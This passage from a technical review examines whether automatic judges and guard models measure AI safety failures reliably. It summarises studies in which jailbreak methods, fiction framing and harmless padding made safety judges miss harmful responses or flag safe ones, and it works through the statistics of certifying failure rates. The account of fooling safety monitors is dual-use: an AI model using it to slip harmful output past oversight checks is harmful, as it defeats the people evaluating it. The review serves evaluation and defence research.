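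Raters can instead select every label they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call these labels a response set. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), a fuller version of the paper, shows how much models differ in choosing one label when more than one is acceptable. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, the chance that a model choosing the negative label would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 10% to 53%.

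The evidence about human raters is partly hypothetical because the existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume a range of values for how often people would have accepted a second label. Few of the tasks concerned harm. The practical advice is still sensible and mostly cheap to follow. Evaluators should tell raters how to resolve borderline cases or give them a clearly defined "maybe" option. Where forced-choice labels already existed, the experiments needed only about 100 items with both kinds of rating to recover most of the benefit.

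### Layered checks in the prompt-wording study

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (August 2026) combines several of these checks. The researchers tested whether one standard wording of a harmful request gives a fair picture of a model's safety. They wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms (the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question) and sent all of them to five models.

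The most dangerous form varied by model. Between 5% and 13% of the requests that a model handled safely in the original wording produced a harmful response in at least one other form. The share of requests that failed in at least one form was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the failure rate of the worst single form.

Because this finding depends on small differences between labels, the researchers checked the judge in several ways. The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none of the five tested models came from its developer. GPT-4o rescored 250 responses spread evenly over the models and forms. A person also labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Their agreement with the judge was κ = 0.86 overall and fairly even across languages (0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for the mixture). The researchers also sent the original requests to two of the models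 five times. The wording of the responses often changed, but no request that first received a safe response later received an unsafe one.

Each validation check covers something different, and some are weaker than they look. The two judges flagged 21 and 19 of the 250 responses, but their 95.2% agreement implies that they flagged only 14 in common. GPT-4o was also one of the five tested models, so it rated some of its own responses. The researchers acknowledge that two model judges may share blind spots, and that a single annotator provided the human reference.

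A more serious gap in the human check is that the researchers did not report the judge's false positive rate (FPR) for each form of a request. A request counts as newly unsafe if the judge flags any of its four rewordings, which gives the judge four chances to make a mistake. With an FPR of just 1% and independent errors, about 4% of safe requests would appear newly unsafe, close to the bottom of the reported range. Repeating the original wording does not test for this, because the judge might err only on particular rewordings, and a kappa of 0.86 does not rule it out.

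They rejected a cheaper scorer for two reasons. First, they cited earlier research in which fine-tuned language models predicted people's judgements of chatbot responses better than gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees using measured features of the text. Second, they ran a phrase-matching detector, which labelled under 1% of responses unsafe, while Claude labelled an average of 8% to 13% unsafe, depending on the form. They called the cheap alternative "non-functional". That verdict is fair for the phrase matcher, but they did not test a feature-based classifier on their own responses, so the study does not show that one would have failed.

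### Certifying a judge's missed-attack rate

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing a judge prompt that comes with a guarantee, whereas a validation study normally ends with an estimate. The judges serve as guard models, and the guarantee limits the share of attacks they allow (1 − TPR, with attacks as the positive class). The method uses only the judge's verdicts because many commercial models do not reveal the underlying probabilities.

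The simpler of their two procedures, CPS, divides the labelled data into three parts:

1. A language model writes 20 candidate prompts using only the training part.
2. Each candidate judges the certification part. From the number of attacks it misses, the researchers calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, an exact limit on the true rate given the count. They divide the permitted 10% chance of error among the 20 candidates, so each bound has only a 0.5% chance of being too low.
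3. Among the candidates whose bound is below the target, they pick the one that allows the most harmless text. The test part then provides a final check.

Dividing the error in step 2 allows for the luck involved in trying 20 prompts, but it makes the test demanding. One dataset had only 149 attacks for certification. To certify a missed-attack rate below 10%, a prompt could miss at most five of them, or 3.4%. CPS certified nothing at that target on this dataset, and it failed in four of 12 prompt-injection settings overall. (Prompt injection hides instructions in text to hijack a model.)

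The second procedure, CRISP, certified a prompt in all 12. It rewrites prompts based on earlier certification results. This would normally invalidate the guarantee, because the prompts could gradually adapt to the certification data. CRISP prevents this by releasing only coarse information about each result and stopping when a fixed allowance runs out.

Every certified prompt kept its missed-attack rate within the target on the test data. Across 50 random divisions of one dataset, CRISP certified a prompt 49 times with a 20% target. All 49 met the target, with an average missed-attack rate of 9%, which suggests that the guarantee is conservative. However, tightening the target from 20% to 10% on the same dataset cut the share of harmless text that one judge allowed from 86% to 58%.

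Targets of 10% to 30% are loose for a screen against serious harm. The certificate covers only the judge's errors, so estimating a model's failure rate requires further statistics. The certificate also assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the certification data. Jawad and colleagues warn that a new mix of attacks or a change of judge model can invalidate it, so the evaluator has to repeat the certification when either changes. They also warn that it does not cover attackers who adapt to the judge.

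### How MLCommons checks its judges

*AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks. The benchmark uses several judge models together, partly so that no judge can favour its own developer's systems. Some judges are fine-tuned for the benchmark, and others are general models with a special prompt. MLCommons keeps their identities secret because a developer who had the same judges could use them to filter a system's responses and earn a perfect score. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the validation.

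A newer benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measures how much attacks weaken a system's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) calibrated its group of model judges against labels from human reviewers. The reviewers agreed with one another more than expected, but the model judges tended to flag safe responses. The researchers left one of the 12 attacks out of the results because the judges could not assess it properly.

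On average, the eight tested systems gave unsafe responses to 11.1% of plain requests and 18.7% of disguised ones. If the judges are more likely to flag safe responses when the request is disguised, part of that rise comes from the judges' errors. Three systems appeared safer on disguised requests, and Maple and colleagues list the judges' behaviour among the possible explanations.

The judges' error rate was above the target MLCommons had set, and the judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so any margin of error would have reflected the choice of prompts but not the judges' mistakes. MLCommons therefore released only an overall grade for each system and results for each type of harm pooled across systems. It plans to publish each system's results by type of harm once it can attach margins of error that include the judges' mistakes.

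## Does a validated scorer stay valid on new models and new attacks?

A validation study measures a scorer's error rates on particular models' responses to particular attacks. Evaluators then apply those rates to models and attacks that did not exist when the study ran. This works only if the relation between scorer and oracle still holds in the new setting.

### How a change in error rates distorts the estimate

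An evaluator who knows the TPR and FPR can solve the flag-rate equation for the failure rate:

estimated failure rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error in this estimate when the two rates come from an old calibration set and no longer fit. They study whether AI agents complete tasks, but the algebra is the same for harm. If R is the new model's true failure rate, then with plenty of data

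error = [R × (change in TPR) + (1 − R) × (change in FPR)] / (old TPR − old FPR)

When harm is rare, R is small, so a change in FPR affects the estimate much more than an equal change in TPR. In the running example, a one-point fall in FPR gave a model with a 2% failure rate an estimated rate of 0.85%, so it appeared to meet the 1% limit. TPR would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.41 to produce the same estimate. A screen is more vulnerable to falls in TPR, because each one lets more harmful responses through.

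A judge's error rates can change even if it isn't shown which model wrote a response, because different models write different kinds of responses. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but 18% to 48% among the longest third. In their own test, on partly simulated data for four agents, the old correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. When people labelled a random sample of each agent's runs, the largest bias fell below 0.3 points.

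Ameur and colleagues tested whether evaluators can avoid new labels by recording how error rates vary across 48 combinations of features such as length and type of task. The average error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when people labelled a random 12% of the runs. Even with 4,800 calibration labels, about a fifth of the new agents' runs fell into combinations with too few labels to use.

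### The coin-flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests transport with human labels on responses to attacks. The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open models, which were two Gemma models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-32B. They used five attack settings:

- Direct prompting sends the plain request, here many times over.
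- GCG adds a suffix to the request and optimises it piece by piece until the model is likely to start complying.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but steers the optimisation with a judge's verdicts.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N scrambles some characters in the request and samples up to 10,000 responses.

People rated 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (a refusal with an explanation) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. A check of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. Raters judged whether the model was complying, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

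The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3). For the main comparison, they cut the data to 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct prompts and on 58% of the larger Gemma's. The paper gives the average over all judges as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

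A different cut-off would not have helped much. AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random safe one, does not depend on the cut-off, and random guessing gives 0.5. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG.

The researchers conclude that judges perform on average about as well as a coin flip in adversarial evaluations, but their data support this only for responses that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. People labelled only those responses. This filtering removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept the safe responses that the first judge had wrongly flagged.

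An invented example shows how much such a filter can matter. Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and a filter and a second judge each have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% but tend to make the same mistakes.

| | Filter flagged | Filter passed | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses that the second judge flags | 171 of 180 | 9 of 20 | 180 of 200 |
| Safe responses that the second judge flags | 392 of 490 | 98 of 9,310 | 490 of 9,800 |

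The second judge has a balanced accuracy of 92.5% on all 10,000 responses. On a balanced sample of the flagged ones, its accuracy is 57.5%, similar to the published result. The four real judges may be much worse than this one on ordinary responses, but we can't tell from labels on the flagged subset. We also can't tell how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it passed, which is another case of verification bias.

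The paper also gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The counts are almost certainly right and the percentages swapped, because the paper says that the number of responses falls steadily from rating 1 to rating 5, so the harmful ones (ratings 3 to 5) can make up at most 60% of the total. People therefore rejected nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags. This is a serious finding, and the filter does not undermine it.

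Published attack success rates depend on the judge's flags, because an attack usually counts as successful on a request if the judge flags any of the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for wrong flags by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed. In the case the researchers highlight, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N samples many responses per request, so it has many chances to find one that the judge wrongly flags.

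This correction can only lower a success rate, because it removes false alarms but doesn't add missed harms. In the invented example, the filter flags 6.7% of responses and 27% of those flags are correct, so the corrected rate is 1.8%, while the true rate is 2%. The correction helps to check inflated claims about a new attack, but it can't certify safety, because that requires an upper limit on the true rate.

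*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports less alarming figures from another human audit. It covered 240 responses, deliberately including many on which automatic judges disagreed. Of the 132 that people could clearly call safe or harmful, GPT-4o judged 103 correctly (about 78%) and Llama Guard 102 (about 77%). The other 108 responses were ambiguous, and leaving them out makes the judges look better. Both audits oversampled difficult material, so their figures don't estimate accuracy on all responses.

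### When judges agree and are wrong

An evaluator without human labels for a new attack might run several judges and trust them where they agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this with a concordance score, which is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. Across the 100 requests, higher concordance did not reliably go with higher accuracy. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong.

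The researchers also checked whether the judges fail on the same responses. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on responses that the other three all got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, the two figures would be about equal. The StrongREJECT filter probably exaggerates this overlap, since it selects responses with something misleading about them. By contrast, the two guards that Chang and colleagues compared were seldom wrong when they agreed. Agreement is therefore some evidence that a score is correct, but how much depends on the material being scored, and the evaluator needs human labels to find out.

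As a remedy, the paper proposes a benchmark of only the 41 requests on which judges did best, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. This makes comparisons between attacks less noisy. It also leaves out the harms that judges handle badly, so a low failure rate on those 41 requests is little evidence about the other 59.

### Missed harms under different attacks

False alarms were the main problem in the coin-flip data, but a new attack can also cause a judge to miss harmful responses. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) put 100 harmful requests through nine kinds of attack and collected 900 responses from each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each judge labelled these responses as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The reference label was the majority of three verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often each judge agreed when the reference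 label was compliance.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B's responses | Gemma-3-12B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2 of 152 | 0 of 128 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 152 | 0 of 128 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14 of 152 | 5 of 128 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53 of 152 | 42 of 128 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 151 of 152 | 119 of 128 |

Llama-3.1-8B labeled none of Gemma's 900 responses as compliance, so an evaluator using it would have reported an attack success rate of zero. Its labels still matched the reference on 78% of the responses, because most were refusals.

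The small judges mostly mislabelled compliant answers as "evasion", and how often they did so depended on the attack. When the attack framed the request as fiction, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B identified none of the 41 compliant answers. Qwen3-8B identified 21 of 30 when the attack began with examples of compliance, but only 95 of 280 across all attacks. Someone who had validated Qwen3-8B only on that attack would expect it to miss 30% of compliant answers, but it missed 66% across all attacks.

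The labelling instructions may explain much of this. They described evasion partly as drifting into fiction, role-play or general education, but several of the attacks use these same forms to disguise a harmful answer. A judge asked only whether a response is harmful might do better, but Bin Safi did not test that. The reference judge, Gemini, is also imperfect. On small samples from the two models, it found compliance rates of about 17% and 15%, while human annotators found 27% and 28%.

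One easy check from the study is to print how often each judge used each label. If a judge almost never uses a label that other competent judges give to a tenth of the responses, its failure rate isn't worth reporting. This check finds a judge that has stopped detecting harm altogether, but it would not reveal a drop in TPR from 90% to 60%.

### Style, apologies and the judge's own instructions

Differences in style between models can alone change a judge's error rates too, as the story rewrites by Eiras and colleagues showed. ShieldGemma missed 70% of harmful responses when they were rewritten as stories, up from 50%, and the HarmBench classifier and WildGuard also missed more. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged more safe responses, 18% compared with 12%. Rewriting the same responses as bullet points made all four guards very slightly more accurate. There were only 50 responses of each kind,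 so the small changes may be noise, but the large ones are not.

Padding responses can reduce a scorer's accuracy far more than changing their style. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four scorers on the original responses, but it missed all 50 harmful ones after the researchers added a long harmless answer to the end of each.

Safe responses often contain apologies, and these can bias a judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) had 11 judges compare the safety of two responses. In one test, the responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. The most affected judge, GPT-4 Turbo, chose the apologetic version almost every time. This test exaggerates the practical effect because the responses don't differ in any other way. A more realistic test added apologies to all of one model's responses and compared them with a different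 model's. This raised the apologetic model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, although with one judge, Command R, it fell by 8.

Rewording responses to make them longer had almost no effect in the realistic test, contrary to the common belief that judges favour long answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges who agreed more with people were not reliably less sensitive to apologies. A panel of three judges with opposing biases did better than most single judges but was still affected. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, and they chose the safer of two responses, which is a different task from labelling one. Newer judges may well be less easily swayed, but the concern remains because developers keep changing how their models decline requests, and a new model may apologise much more or less than those in the calibration set.

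Rewording the judge's prompt can also invalidate a calibration, even if the model under test stays the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 differently worded prompts, all with the same definition of harm, on one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek V3's measured failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Most of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where the rate varied by nearly 40 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Without human labels, the study can't show which wording was best, but it does show that error rates measured with one prompt can't be assumed to apply to another.

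Deliberately changing the definition of harm may have too little effect on a judge's verdicts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they had learned in training.

### Calibrating the score and auditing each new model

*Causal Judge Evaluation* responds to these failures by testing whether the scorer is still valid on every new model. Its method first converts the cheap score into a prediction of the oracle's score, then checks that prediction against a few oracle labels from the new model.

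The conversion uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that may rise or stay flat but never fall. Suppose the automatic scorer gives four responses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the oracle gives them 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The oracle's scores fall from 0.5 to 0.3 between the second and third responses, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.4. The calibrated scores are then 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.45, the same as the oracle's. The two means always match on the calibration data, because replacing scores with their average doesn't change the overall mean.

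A single curve cannot correct a judge that overrates long responses, because a long weak answer and a short good one may get the same score. The recommended version therefore first combines the score with response length in a flexible model, then fits the rising curve to the result.

For the audit, the oracle labels a random sample of the new model's responses. The researchers suggest sampling 50 to 200. The residual for each response is the oracle's score minus the calibrated score. If the mean residual is zero, the calibrated scores give the right average for that model. If a statistical test rejects zero, the evaluator should recalibrate on the new model or decline to report a level. A zero mean residual is a weaker requirement than the one Prentice set for a surrogate, because errors on individual responses may cancel.

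In the main experiment, five systems answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public chats with anonymous models. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system built to give unhelpful and confusing answers. GPT-5 was the oracle, and GPT-4.1 nano, which costs about a sixteenth as much, was the cheap scorer.

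With oracle labels on 5% of the responses, the method ranked 99% of system pairs correctly, at a total cost of $4.05 instead of $55. The average over all the sample sizes and label budgets tested was 94%, which is a better guide to what users should expect. Even without calibration, the scores gave the correct order for 91% of pairs. Ranking was not very hard, because four of the ten pairs include the deliberately bad system.

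Calibration mattered more for the levels. The 95% confidence intervals from raw scores never contained the true value, while the best calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Adding length improved ranking accuracy from 92% to 94% but made the estimated levels slightly less accurate. A certificate depends on a level, so the evidence for using length in one is weak.

The audit passed three of the four new systems and flagged the unhelpful one. The calibrated score correctly ranked that system last but greatly overestimated its quality, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on computer code, the audit also flagged GPT-4o-mini for overrating its own work, with a mean residual of −0.065.

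These experiments all measured general quality, preferences or code correctness, not harm. Quality scores are spread over the whole scale, but nearly all harm labels are "safe", which creates two difficulties.

A calibration curve assumes that the share of flags that are correct stays constant, but for a scorer with fixed error rates, that share changes with the failure rate. If an evaluator calibrates the scorer from the running example on a model that fails 1% of the time and applies it to one that fails 10% of the time, the calibrated estimate is 2.2%. The older correction gives exactly 10% if the TPR and FPR stay fixed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports the same weakness on preference data. When only 30% of the calibration labels were positive, compared with 51% in the test data, its calibrated estimate was 14 points too low, while the older correction was off by less than one point.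 When the two datasets matched, the paper's method was much more precise than the older correction. New attacks are meant to raise the failure rate, so the calibration labels will often not match the new data.

An evaluator can't fix such a mismatch using unlabelled scores alone. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for judges that state how likely an answer is to be correct. Suppose a judge gives identical scores on two new tasks, but 25% of the answers are correct on one and 75% on the other. Any method that sees only the scores must estimate the same accuracy for both, so it is wrong by at least 25 points on one of them. In the paper's experiments, a calibration curve fitted on one task made the judge's probabilities worse in 34% of transfers to another. Fitting the same kind of curve on 16 labels from the new task cut that to 12%.

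The second difficulty is that an audit of 200 responses may be too small to detect a bias that matters. An unhelpful system with a residual of −0.31 is easy to catch. But if a model's true failure rate is 2% and the calibrated scores put it at 1%, the mean residual is only one percentage point, and with 200 labels its standard error is also about one point. That model would usually pass the audit. Afrin and Shihab make the general point that failing to reject a calibration does not validate it. Evaluators should therefore report a confidence interval for the mean residual as well as whether the model passed. For a 1% limit, calibrated scoring may not save many oracle labels anyway, since the zero-failure rule needs only 299.

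Errors can cancel out and leave a mean residual of zero. Suppose half of the test prompts are plain requests and half are written as fiction. The calibrated scores put the failure rate at 3% for plain requests and 1% for fiction, but the true rates are 1% and 3%. Both averages are 2%, so the audit finds nothing wrong. If attackers then switch entirely to fiction, the scores put the failure rate at 1% when it is really 3%. The researchers suggest dividing the responses into ten groups by score and testing the residuals in each. In this example, testing each kind of attack separately would work better, with enough oracle labels for each.

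## Can a biased scorer and a few oracle labels support a certificate?

An evaluator who has oracle labels for a random sample of the new model's responses can estimate the scorer's error rates directly, without relying on error rates from an older model. Because the sample is small, these estimates are rough, and a certificate has to account for that uncertainty. Whether the automatic scores help at all then depends mostly on the scorer's false positive rate and on how the evaluator combines the scores with the oracle labels.

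### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the flag-rate equation for the failure rate gives the correction that goes wrong when the error rates are out of date:

failure rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen described the estimator named after them in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive on an imperfect test is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

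The formula is undefined when the TPR equals the FPR. The tutorial *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a flag is then equally likely for harmful and safe responses, so it carries no information. When the two rates are close, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies noise. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of 1.2 points in the failure rate if TPR − FPR is 0.85, and five points if it is 0.2. The formula can also give impossible failure rates. For example, if TPR − FPR is 0.85 and the FPR is 5%, a model with a 4% flag rate gets a failure rate of −1.2%.

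### The "Noisy but Valid" test

Feng and colleagues avoid the division by moving the limit instead of the estimate. Their test works like this:

1. The oracle and the scorer both label a small calibration set. The evaluator estimates the TPR from its n₁ harmful responses and the FPR from its n₀ safe ones.
2. The evaluator converts the limit α on the failure rate into a limit on the flag rate, α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.
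3. The scorer alone labels a large set of N responses, which gives the observed flag rate.
4. The evaluator lowers α′ by a safety margin to get a cut-off c, and certifies the model if the flag rate is below c.

For 95% confidence, the cut-off is

c = α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ]

The three terms under the root are variances. The first comes from random sampling of the large set and shrinks as the evaluator collects more automatic scores. The other two come from estimating the TPR and FPR on a small sample, and only more oracle labels can reduce them. The TPR term is multiplied by α² and the FPR term by (1 − α)², so when the limit is low, the FPR again matters far more than the TPR.

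### A worked example

Suppose the limit is 5% and the evaluator has 1,000 oracle labels and 10,000 cheap scores. The scorer's TPR is 0.9. For planning, assume that 50 of the 1,000 labelled responses are harmful, the number expected from a model exactly at the limit.

With the oracle labels alone, the cut-off is 5% − 1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 3.87%. The evaluator can certify the model if the oracle finds that at most 38 of the 1,000 responses are harmful, and an exact binomial calculation gives the same limit. A model whose true failure rate is 3.87% passes about half the time, so a higher cut-off makes the test more useful.

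If the scorer's FPR is 5%, a model at the limit produces about 925 flags in 10,000 responses, but a model must produce fewer than 800 to pass, which corresponds to a failure rate below 3.5%. The 10,000 extra scores therefore make the test harder for a safe model to pass. If the FPR is 1%, the cutoff is a failure rate of 4.2%, and the extra scores help.

The shares of the variance show why:

| Source of uncertainty | Share if FPR is 5% | Share if FPR is 1% |
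|---|---|---|
| Luck of the draw in 10,000 cheap scores | 14% | 27% |
| TPR, estimated from 50 harmful responses | 8% | 24% |
| FPR, estimated from 950 safe responses | 78% | 49% |

More cheap scores would not rescue the scorer with the 5% FPR. Even an unlimited number would raise its figure only to 3.6%, still below the 3.87% from oracle labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test beats the oracle labels alone, assuming plenty of cheap scores. With R for the true failure rate, it is

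(TPR − FPR)² > [ α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

If a model is close to the 5% limit and the scorer's TPR is 0.9, the scorer's FPR has to be below about 3.4%, or below about 2.7% with only 10,000 automatic scores.

The test can do worse than the oracle labels alone because it uses the 1,000 labels only to estimate the TPR and FPR, even though they also provide a direct estimate of the failure rate.

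### What the experiments show

Feng and colleagues ran the test on three datasets, repeating each comparison 1,000 times. Jigsaw and Hate Speech are collections of online comments. Two very small language models classified these comments, and each wrong classification counted as a failure. SafeRLHF is closer to a safety evaluation because its labels concern responses written by Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. Llama-3.1-8B judged all three datasets, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B also judged the Alpaca responses.

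The test kept its Type I error at about 5% throughout. When the judge was accurate, it certified good models considerably more often than using the oracle labels alone, but not when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than either method. These experiments are reassuring about failure rates in the tens of per cent, such as one classifier's 41% error rate on Hate Speech, but they provide little evidence about limits of 5% or less.

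No practical method matched a version of the test that was given the judge's true error rates in advance. In the worked example, knowing these rates would remove the last two variance terms. The failure rate at which a model has an even chance of passing would then rise from 3.5% to 4.4% with an FPR of 5%, and from 4.2% to 4.6% with an FPR of 1%. Having to estimate the error rates therefore removes most of the benefit the first scorer could provide.

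### Does the guarantee hold in small samples?

Feng and colleagues claim "finite-sample" control of the Type I error, meaning that the 5% limit holds for any sample size, but their theorem only bounds the error by 5% plus an extra amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, 1/√n₁ and 1/√n₀. The theorem gives no value for this extra amount. With 50 harmful responses, 1/√n₁ is 0.14, so the theorem alone would not rule out an error rate well above 5%.

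The extra amount comes from treating the estimates as if they followed a normal distribution with a known spread. This approximation is very poor when the calibration set contains few harmful responses. Suppose the scorer never flags a safe response and has a true TPR of 80%. Suppose also that the calibration set contains five harmful responses, about what 100 labels would yield at a 5% failure rate. There is a 33% chance that the scorer flags all five. In that case, the estimated TPR is 100%, the formula sets its variance to zero, and the cut-off is a flag rate of 4.6%. A model at the limit has a flag rate of 4%, so it nearly always passes, and the true Type I error is therefore about 33%.

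In an appendix to the paper, four calibration sets of 25 gave estimated FPRs of 53%, 0%, 16% and 8% for the same judge. With the 53% estimate, the test certified a classifier that was wrong 41% of the time as meeting a 30% limit. Feng and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate disagreements between methods, so they are not typical draws.

The problem is much smaller in the worked example, because a scorer with a TPR of 90% would flag all 50 harmful responses only 0.5% of the time. The test is a reasonable approximation there, but it is not a finite-sample guarantee. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may be poor when calibration sets are extremely small or failures are rare, and they suggest exact Clopper–Pearson bounds for those cases.

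Exact bounds make certification harder, though. A simple version gives a third of the permitted 5% error to each of the three unknowns (the TPR, the FPR and the flag rate) and assumes the least favourable value of each. With the 5% FPR scorer, a model's failure rate must be as low as about 2% to have an even chance of being certified. A cleverer construction could do better, but an evaluator who needs an exact guarantee can easily use the oracle labels alone, which already provide one at 38 harmful responses.

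### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference keeps the direct evidence in the oracle labels. Its plain form is the simple correction of the scorer's average by its measured error:

estimate = mean cheap score + mean of (oracle label − cheap score)

The evaluator never has to estimate the TPR or the FPR. But this form can be worse than the oracle labels alone, as it was for phrase matching, and the remedy is a weight λ. Write Y for the oracle label, S for the cheap score and n for the number of oracle labels:

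estimate = mean Y in the sample + λ × (mean S in the large set − mean S in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the scorer, and setting it to 1 gives the plain method. If there are so many cheap scores that the mean of S is practically known, the variance of the estimate is

[ Var(Y) − 2λ × Cov(Y, S) + λ² × Var(S) ] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, S)/Var(S). Putting that value back in gives

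variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/n

Here ρ is the correlation between the score and the oracle label, and Var(Y)/n is the variance of the estimate from oracle labels alone. This kind of averaging can therefore reduce the variance to 1 − ρ² times that value at best, however many responses the evaluator scores. If the evaluator first calibrates the score, so that each value equals the average oracle label among responses that receive it, the best weight is 1 and ρ is the correlation between the calibrated score and the oracle label.

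In the worked example, ρ² is 0.41 for the scorer with a 5% FPR and 0.73 for the scorer with a 1% FPR. The next table gives, for each method, the failure rate at which a model has a 50% chance of passing the 5% limit. All the figures use the normal approximation.

| Method | FPR 5% | FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle labels alone | 3.87% | 3.87% |
| "Noisy but Valid" test | 3.53% | 4.19% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 3.74% | 4.27% |
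| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 4.10% | 4.34% |
| Known TPR and FPR | 4.44% | 4.58% |

With the best weight, even the scorer with the 5% FPR helps. Its 10,000 scores make 1,000 oracle labels as informative as about 1,590 labels alone. With the better scorer, the same 1,000 labels are as informative as about 2,970. If an oracle label costs $1 and a score costs $0.01, the evaluator spends $110 on scores, including those for the calibration set, and saves about $590 on labels with the first scorer or $1,970 with the better one.

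The evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same small sample, which brings back the small-sample problem. If the calibration set contains no harmful responses, the estimated covariance is zero, and so are the weight, the estimated failure rate and its estimated standard error. The version of the test in Feng and colleagues' appendix then certifies the model regardless of the automatic scores. For a model whose true failure rate is at a 5% limit, this happens more than 5% of the time unless the sample has at least 59 labels, the number that the zero-failure rule requires. With fewer labels, the test therefore exceeds a 5% Type I error level, although Feng and colleagues describe it as trivial to show that tests based on prediction-powered inference stay below the chosen level. Calculating the variance at the limit instead of at the estimate removes this particular problem.

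*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software that stabilises the weight when labels are few. Its simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2. By that rule, the scorer with the 5% FPR barely qualifies. The software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum suits comparisons of ordinary quality scores but is far too low for certifying safety, because at a 5% failure rate, a random sample of 15 responses has a 46% chance of containing no harmful ones.

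Arawjo also warns that good agreement between the judge and people does not justify skipping the correction. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, he found that raw judge scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was "almost perfect".

### The factor-of-two limit

How large ρ² can be depends on how the scorer's mistakes compare with the model's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge that is no more accurate than the evaluated model can at best halve the number of oracle labels. Their precise condition is

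0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the oracle ≤ evaluated model's score

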